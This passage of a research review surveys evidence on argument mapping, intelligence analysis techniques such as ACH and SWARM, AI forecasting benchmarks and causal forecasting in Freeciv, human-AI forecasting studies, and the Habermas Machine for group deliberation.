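Tim van Gelder developed argument-mapping software and a course around it at the University of Melbourne. His *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (2015) pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester mapping course. The average gain was about 0.7 standard deviations, enough to move an average student above roughly 76% of the class's starting scores. In the 15 most intensive courses, it was 0.85. Students gain about 0.11 from a semester at university anyway, so the courses seem to have added around 0.6. Van Gelder cites Abrami and colleagues'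 review of 117 studies, in which critical-thinking teaching of all kinds produced an average effect of 0.34.

These averages combine results from different tests. Hitchcock's *The Effectiveness of Computer-Assisted Instruction in Critical Thinking* compares courses whose students all took the same multiple-choice test, the California Critical Thinking Skills Test.

| Course | Students | Gain in standard deviations |
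|---|---|---|
| Introductory philosophy, Fullerton, 1990 | 90 | 0.14 |
| Critical thinking, Fullerton, 1990 | 262 | 0.32 |
| Half philosophy, half critical thinking, Monash, 2001 | 174 | 0.28 |
| Critical thinking with practice software, McMaster, 2001 | 278 | 0.49 |
| Argument mapping, Melbourne, 2000 | 50 | 0.88 |
| Argument mapping, Melbourne, 2001 | 61 | 0.89 |
| Argument mapping, Melbourne, 2002 | 117 | 0.73 |

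Van Gelder may simply have been an inspiring teacher of his own method, as Twardy suspected. Twardy taught at Monash University, which had accepted a challenge to compare its teaching with Melbourne's and had lost badly. In 2002, as a fairly inexperienced postdoc, he took over the Melbourne lectures to see what would happen. The class still gained about 0.72, even though he admitted to teaching the first half of the course poorly. This is evidence against his suspicion but doesn't rule it out, because van Gelder still taught two of the nine discussion groups and kept working on the course materials.

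A Princeton seminar in which students mapped arguments from philosophy texts produced a gain of similar size. Its students also wrote more accurate and better organised essays than students who hadn't taken it.

### Practice, outlines and doubtful tests

Students choose their own courses, so the groups in Hitchcock's table may have differed from the start. According to van Gelder, by 2015 nobody had run a large trial that randomly assigned students to either a mapping course or a similar course without maps.

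The argument-mapping courses also included a lot of practice, which may explain much of the gain. Students at McMaster improved by half a standard deviation using software that gave them exercises with instant feedback and let them drag sentences into ready-made diagrams, but didn't let them draw their own maps. At Melbourne, students who practised more improved more, though keen students may practise more and also improve more for other reasons.

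A controlled trial from Galway, reported in *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* (2011), came closer to separating the effect of mapping from the effect of practice. Over eight weeks, 81 psychology students learned to map arguments, learned to write them as indented outlines, or did neither. Mappers and outliners both did better than the third group on inductive reasoning. Mappers also did better than the third group at evaluating arguments, and outliners did better than the third group at analysing them. There was no significant difference between mapping and outlining.

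With about 27 students in each group, the trial had less than a 50% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 between the two methods, so maps could still be somewhat better. But outlines could plausibly work just as well, since the argument about injecting rooms is clear as an indented list.

Van der Brugge (2018), in *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking*, concludes that most critical-thinking tests fail the usual standards for psychological measurement. Even the reliable ones may measure little more than intelligence or careful reading. Van der Brugge also reviewed a Melbourne project from 2011 and 2012 that combined mapping with other proven teaching methods and had mixed results. In her view, the case for mapping is still clearer than for any other method, but maps probably work by helping teachers teach.

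More recent work hasn't settled the question. *Charting the field* (2025) reviews 45 studies of argument diagrams in higher education. Thirty-four were quasi-experiments, which generally don't assign people to groups at random, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. Researchers mostly assessed test scores, essays or the diagrams themselves.

It seems safe to conclude that a semester of analyzing arguments makes students better at it, probably by more than an ordinary course does. There is much less reason to think that the diagrams themselves cause the improvement, or that these students make better decisions afterward.

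### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Working officials rarely have time for a semester-long course, so intelligence agencies rely on quicker procedures. One of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. American and British government handbooks recommend it.

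The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst drops evidence that fits every explanation equally well, since it doesn't help choose between them, then adds up only the negative ratings and chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it.

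Suppose a foreign power station has shut down, and analysts want to know whether routine repairs or sabotage caused it. The ratings in this example are invented.

| Evidence | Routine repairs | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| It is the usual season for repairs | +2 | 0 |
| Spare parts arrived the week before | +2 | 0 |
| The station has doubled its guards | −1 | +1 |
| Sum of negative ratings | −1 | 0 |

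ACH favours sabotage because it ignores the two pieces of evidence that strongly suggest repairs. Bayes' rule would use all three pieces. Suppose each of those two is three times as likely if the cause was repairs, and the extra guards are three times as likely if it was sabotage. If the explanations start out equally likely and the pieces of evidence are independent, the odds are 3 × 3 ÷ 3, or 3 to 1 in favour of repairs.

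ACH also has no step for base rates, which are how common each explanation is before anyone looks at the evidence. If power stations shut for repairs nine times as often as for sabotage, the odds rise to 27 to 1.

In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the technique (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. A random half had a half-day of ACH training before the task, and the other half had it afterwards. The task was to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and 12 clues, such as the languages he spoke.

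The ACH group did no better than the control group. Of the analysts using ACH, 36% chose the correct tribe, compared with 33% of the control group. Only 12% of the ACH group took the tribes' population shares into account, compared with 52% of the control group. Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table.

Most of the 25 also didn't follow the method. Only five counted just the evidence against each tribe, as ACH requires, while 19 counted the evidence for and against. Counting both was arguably more sensible, but it means the experiment tested ACH as analysts use it after a short course. A group that followed every step might have done better or worse.

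ACH did make analysts much better at recognising which clues were informative. The ACH group's ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with an objective measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the control group. Yet within the ACH group, those who rated the clues better were hardly any more accurate about the tribe.

Simple arithmetic improved accuracy more than the technique did. The probabilities an analyst gave for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% with ACH and 154% without it. Adjusting each analyst's figures to total 100% cut the average error by 35%, and averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts brought the reduction to 61%. Some of this improvement would occur even with random guesses, because averaging removes extreme answers. Still, a very basic bounded tool could do both steps instantly.

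Heuer had argued in 2009 that critics should judge ACH by the quality of the analysis rather than by accuracy. Defenders could add that the task listed all four possible answers, so it couldn't show whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they would have missed. Dhami and colleagues reply that a technique that doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. That is reasonable for weighing evidence but less convincing for generating explanations, since the task already supplied them.

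Other trials have also been discouraging. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti was the work of a gang or a street artist, using vague reports from informants of varying reliability. People who used ACH were no more consistent than people who used no technique. The participants were members of the public, but Karvetski and Mandel also describe a 2019 study by Whitesmith in which ACH failed to reduce confirmation bias. In another experiment, people using ACH treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent. An analyst who treated the answers of two similar AI models as independent would count any shared mistake twice.

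A pilot study by the research organisation RAND found more favourable results for structured techniques in general. Intelligence reports that used them tended to cover a wider range of possible outcomes. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the reports gave a high probability to the outcomes that happened.

### SWARM and TRACE

In 2016 IARPA, a research agency that serves American intelligence agencies, began a more ambitious attempt called CREATE. Four university-led teams built online systems that combined structured techniques with crowdsourcing. IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation (CREATE)* describes a plan for three phases over four and a half years, but the programme ended in February 2020, about a year early.

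SWARM, a University of Melbourne system, let groups reason together and draft a shared report, using a new technique called "Contending Analyses". *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) compared reports professional analysts wrote on SWARM with reports they wrote using their organisations' normal methods. The SWARM reports were much better reasoned (d = 1.37). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average SWARM report was better reasoned than about 91% of the ordinary ones.

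The SWARM result is consistent with the British experiment, which found no gain in accuracy from ACH, because SWARM reports were scored on the quality of their reasoning, and a well-reasoned report can still be wrong. The SWARM comparison also changed several things at once, so it can't separate the benefit of the structure from that of working on a shared platform.

Scoring the reasoning in real intelligence reports is even harder. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI rating scale issues abound*, points out that there is no independent measure of the reports' quality to check the official American rating scale against. Van Gelder was a member of the SWARM team.

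TRACE, another CREATE system, gave people tools for reasoning without making them follow a set order. In an experiment with American graduates recruited online, TRACE users reasoned better than both people who followed a typical technique step by step and people who used no technique. This fits the British experiment, where most analysts departed from the prescribed steps. People may get more from a tool that lets them work in their own order, though this experiment, too, scored reasoning rather than accuracy.

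SWARM has also had one prominent use outside intelligence. According to IARPA's *Intelligence Value*, about 100 researchers from eight Australian universities used it in April 2020 to compare ways of relaxing the country's COVID-19 restrictions, and delivered a report to the health minister within three weeks. This shows that the platform can organise a large group quickly, but not that the advice was better than the same people would have given by email.

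### What a language model could add

A language model could draw argument maps for people or help them make their own, and there is more evidence for helping them make their own. Van Gelder thought a shortage of skilled teachers was a key obstacle to wider use of mapping, because students need good feedback on every map, and he called for software to provide that feedback. A language model could point out that a student's conclusion contains a "should" that none of the premises supports, and leave the student to find the missing claim. It could probably also catch the kinds of gaps the Rabbit Rule misses.

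The classroom results don't apply if the model draws the whole argument map, because those students improved by doing the work themselves. A finished map takes away that practice, much as direct answers did in the experiments on fractions. A finished map might still help an official who has ten minutes to understand a dispute, but researchers would have to test that separately.

They would also need to measure whether the maps improve people's judgment. The easiest way to score an AI's map is to compare it with an expert's, but this measures only the quality of the map. A perfect map of the injecting-rooms argument would include the premise that Australia is like the other countries, but it wouldn't help the reader decide whether that is true. A test of judgment would give people questions with known answers, show a random half the AI's maps, and compare how often each group was right.

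The 2026 experiments on house prices and on AI forecasting measured judgment but didn't use maps. Questions from an AI didn't make people more accurate overall, but planning before searching seemed to help an AI forecaster. *Charting the field* offers little evidence about newer AI mapping tools because its search for studies took place in February 2024.

### From better reasoning to better decisions

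After the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's weapons, the United States adopted official standards for intelligence analysis, such as explaining uncertainty and considering alternatives. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, identifies three assumptions behind these standards: that different readers can apply them consistently, that they capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. The paper's experiments gave some support to the first two assumptions, at least when the readers had training. The researchers left the third for a later study.

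The estimated gain in accuracy depends heavily on that third assumption. If better reasoning does cause better forecasts, and the correlation between a report's reasoning score and its accuracy is 0.3, then an improvement in reasoning of 1.37 standard deviations, like SWARM's, would raise accuracy by about 0.4 standard deviations (1.37 × 0.3). If the correlation were 0.1, the gain would be only about 0.14, which is small by the usual convention.

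Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and asked experienced analysts to turn the wording into probabilities, which the researchers could then score for accuracy. The same approach could test whether structured arguments improve judgment, using reports from teams randomly assigned to a structured method or their usual one. Both groups would need the same amount of time and number of people, since otherwise the structured teams might do better only because they put in more work.

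Even accurate reports may not change decisions. The political scientist Richard Betts argued that in famous intelligence failures, the decision-makers who read the analysis usually made the worst mistakes. Marcoci and colleagues recount that before the invasion of Iraq, the only American intelligence official who had met the informant "Curveball" warned the CIA that the informant might not be credible. A senior CIA officer replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said". Even a perfect map of the evidence would have made little difference, because leaders had already made the decision.

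A trial of decisions would therefore have to reach officials while they were still undecided and follow what happened afterwards. It would also have to be large. If ordinary briefings led to the better choice half the time and structured ones 60% of the time, researchers would need nearly 400 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Local governments make enough similar decisions about roads and school repairs for such a trial, but decisions about war are far too rare.

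## Do AI forecasts improve strategic decisions?

AI forecasting tools are comparatively easy to test because a forecast is easier to score than the reasoning in a report. But most tests measure accuracy, and a government with an accurate forecast may still not know what to do.

### Scoring a forecast

Most of these tests use the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives a ceasefire an 80% chance of lasting a year scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it lasts and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it collapses.

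Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect to score 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90% can expect 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, the same as one who always says 50%. In general, saying *p* when the true chance is *q* adds (*p* − *q*)² to the expected score.

The Brier score is a poor way to judge forecasts of rare disasters. Forecasting 0% when the true chance is 2% worsens the expected score by only 0.0004, yet a government that believed that forecast would make no preparations.

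### From a question to a probability

One question in a 2026 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus was whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. A system like Cassi AI's would break this into smaller questions, such as whether OpenAI has hired banks and how long similar companies took to file, then search for recent news on each.

A language model then reads the material and makes a forecast. Metaculus runs simple bots and instructs them to state the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer, and to keep in mind that the world usually changes slowly. Each bot forecasts five times and combines the results. If it takes the median, forecasts of 4%, 6%, 7%, 10% and 30% become 7%, so a single extreme forecast has little effect.

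Many systems finish by adjusting the combined forecast for past over- or underconfidence. This adjustment improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 Metaculus analyses. The best bots in an autumn 2025 tournament cost about $1.40 per question. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of top human forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

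### Level with the best humans

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have made unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters. If Cassi AI's leading system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time (p = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

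Half the questions in each round come from data series such as share prices, and AI had caught up with superforecasters on those by May. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on these questions too.

Metaculus recruits ten professional forecasters each season and compares them with a team of the ten best bots. If an event happens, the bots' score on that question is

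100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

so a negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each season:

| Season | Bots' average score | Clear human win? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
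| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the professionals said 80% and the event happened, the bots would score −20 for saying 65% and −0.26 for saying 79.8%. The summer gap had a p-value of 0.935, so it is not evidence that the professionals were better. However, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

The conditions probably favoured the humans. In the spring tournament, professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while bots had 90 minutes. Adding more bots didn't help. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes.

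The forecaster De Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, but now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus results support the same conclusion.

### An old baseline and borrowed prices

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' predictions in July 2024. The superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. The institute compares their forecasts with those of newer AI systems by adjusting for each question's difficulty, and it accepts that this method becomes less reliable over time.

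This criticism of ForecastBench is fair, but it doesn't apply to Metaculus, which uses new human forecasts every season and lets its professionals talk to each other. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's earlier results as evidence that humans were still well ahead of AI, but the 2026 results don't support that claim.

Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were clearly less accurate than the market. None was clearly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison slightly favored the market, because it used prices ten days newer than the ones forecasters had seen.

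Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to showing a real advantage over the market. Both had seen the market prices, so copying those prices doesn't explain why Cassi's system did as well as the superforecasters. But the results suggest that much of the accuracy on these questions comes from the crowd. On an index where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own simple models scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't. These models had no access to news, so a full system would lose less without the price.

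Leaders often have no crowd forecast to draw on. For instance, nobody can bet publicly on the result of a secret negotiation. Good Judgment also complains that its clients don't bring questions like those in ForecastBench, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. The type of question does affect how well models forecast. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving models recent news improved their forecasts in some subjects and made them worse in others, partly because the models gave rumours too much weight.

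### What a decision needs

Suppose evacuating a town costs 10 units, and a flood that catches people at home costs 100. The town should evacuate whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%. If a tool corrects the estimate from 60% to the true figure of 40%, the expected Brier score improves by 0.04, but the town should evacuate either way. If the tool corrects an estimate of 8% to the true figure of 12%, the score improves by only 0.0016, but the town now evacuates, as it should.

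Leaders also need to know what their own actions would change. For example, a government deciding whether to send peacekeepers to protect a ceasefire might have records of 100 similar ceasefires.

| Situation | Ceasefires | Collapsed within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tense, with peacekeepers | 30 | 15 (50%) |
| Tense, without peacekeepers | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Calm, with peacekeepers | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Calm, without peacekeepers | 50 | 10 (20%) |

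A plain forecast is the chance that a ceasefire will collapse, whatever anyone does. Here it is 34%, because 34 of the 100 collapsed.

A conditional forecast might give the chance that a ceasefire will collapse if peacekeepers are sent. Of the 40 ceasefires with peacekeepers, 16 (40%) collapsed, compared with 18 of the 60 (30%) without them. An official who treated these rates as advice would decide against sending peacekeepers.

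That would be a mistake, because peacekeepers reduced the risk in both tense and calm places. They only look harmful because governments mostly sent them where trouble was likely. A causal forecast estimates how sending peacekeepers would change the risk of collapse. Since 40% of the ceasefires were tense, the collapse rate would be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26% if peacekeepers were sent to all of them, and 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44% if they were sent to none.

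If *Y* is a collapse and *X* is the presence of peacekeepers, the three forecasts are

P(*Y*) = 34%, P(*Y* | *X*) = 40%, P(*Y* | do(*X*)) = 26%

where "do" means that somebody sets *X* deliberately instead of just observing it. The calculation assumes that tension is the only thing that affects both where peacekeepers go and whether the ceasefire lasts.

A forecaster who answered 40% to the conditional question would be exactly right and could still mislead the government. Prediction markets have the same problem, because they can pay out only on events that people observe. Alexander reports, from conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, that an AI might get around this by making a separate forecast for every combination of background factors. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which would be tedious for people to forecast but easy for software. At least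 one company does something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method would fail if the forecaster left out an important factor.

AI systems seem weaker on conditional questions than on plain ones. The institute tested this about a year before Alexander wrote, and the systems of the time did significantly worse. In November 2026, the experts Alexander spoke to still thought AI was behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. They expected results from a new test within a few months.

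### Replaying the same game

Causal forecasts are hard to score because history happens only once, but a computer game can restart from the same point. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) describes a test based on Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations build cities, trade and fight. The researchers save a game, copy it and change one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury. The software then plays on, and they score forecasts against what happens in the altered game. The first trials covered only two kinds of change, and the researchers present these trials as demonstrations.

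Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, went much further, with 475 game worlds, 11 kinds of change and 11 language models. They scored predicted effects with a measure called capture:

capture = 1 − (total error in predicted effects / total size of real effects)

Capture is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for one who always predicts no effect. If a change gives a civilisation 10 extra cities and a model predicts 25, capture is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5.

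Most models predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but all 11 had negative capture in the main test, meaning that predicting no change would have been more accurate. Nine scored below −0.3. The models' forecasts also tended to shift about as much after trivial changes as after real ones. A leader using such a model might correctly learn that a policy would help, but have little idea whether the benefit would justify the cost.

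Some of the error was unavoidable, because chance events in the game limited even a perfect forecaster to a score of about 0.39. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 on its own and 0.13 with a manual on the game's rules and a set of tools. Background knowledge and a better procedure therefore greatly improved its forecasts without giving it any power to act.

Li and colleagues also tested whether advice helped. An AI player made a plan in each of 36 worlds, then either reviewed the plan itself or got advice from one of four models. Advice from Sol and Claude Opus 5 improved its score by 1.40 and 1.28 points more than self-review did. Advice from Kimi K3 lowered it by 0.66, although Kimi was the best of the four at plain forecasting. This is some reason not to choose an adviser by its forecasting record alone, though four advisers are too few to show a general pattern and the player was an AI rather than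 a person.

Whether advice helped could depend on specific judgments. In one game, the player had treated a possible loss as certain. Opus corrected this and told the player to spend its remaining gold on a single strong defender, which saved two cities. In another, Sol recommended a tax rise to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and the tax rise slowed research.

### Sudden breaks and AI progress

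More capable models can also be worse at forecasting when fast growth might suddenly stop. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave models data from the early weeks of 1,339 American measles outbreaks from before the vaccine. More capable models were better at predicting cases two weeks ahead but worse at 20 weeks, because they set the top of their range too high and most outbreaks faded. The same pattern appeared in forecasts of house prices before the 2008 crash and of hyperinflation. In one Brazilian case, Claude Opus 4.6's output mentioned that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but its forecast still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

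Yes-or-no questions hide this failure. When asked whether cases will pass 1,000, a forecaster who expects 2,000 gets the same score as one who expects two million, though a health ministry would need far more hospital beds in the second case. The real-world tests allowed only minimal reasoning, so they may understate what the models could do. But when Merrill and colleagues let some models reason more in the Freeciv version, the pattern grew stronger.

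Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI itself. Alexander says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem by the end of the year, but it solved one within months. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

If an event given a 5% chance happens, that doesn't show much, since one in 20 such events should happen. Repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying, but they aren't independent, because a single wrong belief about the speed of AI research would spoil many forecasts at once. Some experts told Alexander that they don't see a special problem here. Simple extrapolation did fairly well in one case. In October 2025, the institute used a trend line to predict that AI would match superforecasters in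 November 2026, and it reported parity about four months before that date.

The errors matter for Finnveden's argument that better-calibrated beliefs would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover, because forecasters have done badly at predicting AI progress. Developers can't fix the problem by telling models to expect more growth, since that would make forecasts of epidemics and inflation even worse.

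### People with AI help

An accurate AI forecast helps only if the person who receives it uses it well. In the largest experiment on this, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). People with a strong AI assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group, who had a weaker model that didn't give forecasts.

The researchers designed one version of the assistant to reason like a superforecaster. They told another to be overconfident and ignore base rates, but it helped nearly as much. People may have filtered out its bad advice, or gained mainly from having any capable model to talk to. The researchers found no consistent sign that the assistants made the crowd's combined forecast worse. With only six questions, one odd result could change the estimates a lot. Leaving out a single question raised the superforecasting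 assistant's benefit to 41% and the biased one's to 29%.

The models in that experiment forecast poorly on their own. Now that AI can match the best human forecasters, a person who edits its forecast may make it worse. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a small pilot study with real prediction-market questions.

| Group | People | Average Brier score |
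|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 0.055 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, hardly better than people without it. But they included one group that did worse than a coin toss and another that did better than any of the four models. People in the best group scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other points of view.

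Ming sorted people into these groups afterwards, and two of them had only nine members, so the differences may not appear in a larger study. Ming also had to exclude one participant whose Brier score was below zero, which is impossible and suggests a data error. Still, the middle group's results are a plausible warning about officials who ask an AI to confirm what they already think.

Results for business decisions are similar. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked 346 managers, three investors and a range of AI models to predict which of 30 new technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. The best model put 79% of pairs of projects in the right order, compared with about 60% for the best human. Combining human and AI judgments did no better than the best model alone.

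Csaszar and colleagues also describe two 2026 experiments on using AI to help make strategic decisions. Kanis and colleagues found that using a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a problem, but didn't necessarily make their predictions more accurate. Camuffo and colleagues found that the tool's design affected whether people evaluated its advice critically or just handed it the task.

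Better forecasts don't guarantee better results. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study in which AI help made bakeries' sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell. Sales may have fallen because baking close to the expected demand leaves shelves empty on busy days. The bakers also needed to know how much a lost sale cost them compared with an unsold loaf, which a sales forecast doesn't include.

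### Tests of forecasts and decisions

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should address Good Judgment's objection that the human baseline is old. Addressing its other objections would require having the humans work in teams and update their forecasts, and taking questions from people with real decisions to make. Some of the questions should have no market price. Where a price exists, the institute could follow Dominus's suggestion and publish the score a forecaster would get by copying that price.

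Researchers could test causal forecasts by asking AI systems to predict the results of randomised trials before anyone knows them. Because these trials assign a policy at random, the difference in outcomes between people who get it and people who don't is a fair measure of its effect. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) offers an easier method for cases where there is no trial. It used earlier data to estimate what would have happened without each policy change on the Chinese social network Weibo, then asked people and models whether the change had raised, lowered or barely altered activity. Errors in those estimates could make the answer key wrong, and the 40 questions covered only five policy events.

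Testing whether forecasts improve decisions would take a different experiment. Human committees could play from the same saved Freeciv game with no AI, plain forecasts, or causal forecasts. Researchers could run each committee's plan dozens of times to separate good judgment from luck, and should also run a plan that an AI wrote alone. If the committees with causal forecasts did best, that would support giving leaders forecasting tools and leaving the choice to them. If the AI's plan won and the committees only made it worse, better forecasts alone would not be enough to make the committees' decisions wiser.

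## Does AI help small groups deliberate better?

A committee with an accurate forecast still has to agree on what to do about it, and its discussion can easily go wrong. Some members stay quiet, others only defend what they already think, and the group may settle on the first idea that nobody attacks. Google DeepMind has tested two remedies. The Habermas Machine writes statements that people on both sides of an issue can accept. The other tool only asks each member questions before the discussion starts.

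### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

The system takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it on British adults, usually in groups of five. The members never talk to each other. Each spends five minutes writing an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and a language model turns these opinions into 16 possible group statements.

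A smaller model then predicts how each member would rank the 16 statements, based on what that person wrote. The system combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements in pairs. Suppose two of the five members rank statement A first. The other three rank A last, but each has a different favourite among B, C and D, which are almost identical. If everyone had a single vote, A would win with two. Under the Schulze method, A loses because B, C and D each beat it by three to two.

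The system repeats this simulated election to produce several statements. The members rank these themselves, and the same rule picks a winner. Each member then writes a private criticism of the winner, and the system drafts new versions that take the criticisms into account. The members vote again, then say whether they prefer the original winner or the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

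Tessler and colleagues trained both models on ratings and rankings from earlier groups, so the system learned to write statements people would endorse. Strictly speaking, rewarding the system for getting its output accepted breaks one of the conditions for a bounded tool. This seems less dangerous here than with an adviser, since the statement is supposed to express the group's own views. But the training could still favour vague wording that nobody objects to.

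### Endorsement, agreement and minorities

Tessler and colleagues ran experiments with 5,734 people in total. To compare the AI system with human mediators, they recruited 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had some training and earned a bonus whenever the group liked their statement best. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The AI wrote longer statements (126 words on average, against 105), but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. Professional mediators might have done better than these participants.

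The criticism stage also helped. People preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers had another 245 people write criticisms and then compare statements that used them with ones that ignored them. They too preferred the statements that used their criticisms.

The researchers measured agreement within a group as the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other. A group that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60. Among 1,692 people in the three main experiments, agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five usually moves the score by 40 points, so the average gain equals about one person switching in every five discussions. In one of the experiments, the share of groups that agreed unanimously rose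 from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Agreement did not rise among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. The Habermas Machine therefore did more than expose people to other views. But the 372 couldn't reply to one another, so the comparison doesn't show that the machine works better than an ordinary conversation.

The researchers estimated how much each side's opinions had influenced the statements, using software that placed each text on a line between "yes" and "no". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so criticism gave them slightly more than their share. But people's own opinions tended to move toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

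Most of the participants were volunteers from an online recruitment site. For a "virtual citizens' assembly", Tessler and colleagues recruited 200 people representative of the British population and had them discuss nine questions over three weekly sessions. Agreement rose by a similar amount. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to get rose from 39% to 51%. Shifts were weaker on three other questions, and opinion on Brexit didn't move. The researchers found no clear sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts, though a test of this size could miss a modest effect. Unlike most real assemblies, this one had no expert witnesses and no stage for finding facts.

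### What agreement leaves out

These experiments measured whether people endorsed the statements and agreed with each other, but not whether the groups reached better conclusions. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so if all five members of a group wrongly believe that crime is rising, it could write a statement based on that belief that they all endorse.

Moving towards the majority helps only if the majority is usually right. Suppose five members each independently have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. The majority will be right about 68% of the time, so a group that follows it does better than a typical member. If each member has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 32% of the time, and following it makes the group less accurate, even though agreement would rise just as much.

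Some democratic theorists object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) concludes from their criticisms that people should be able to trace how a statement used their contribution and challenge it.

### Reasoning alone and reasoning with others

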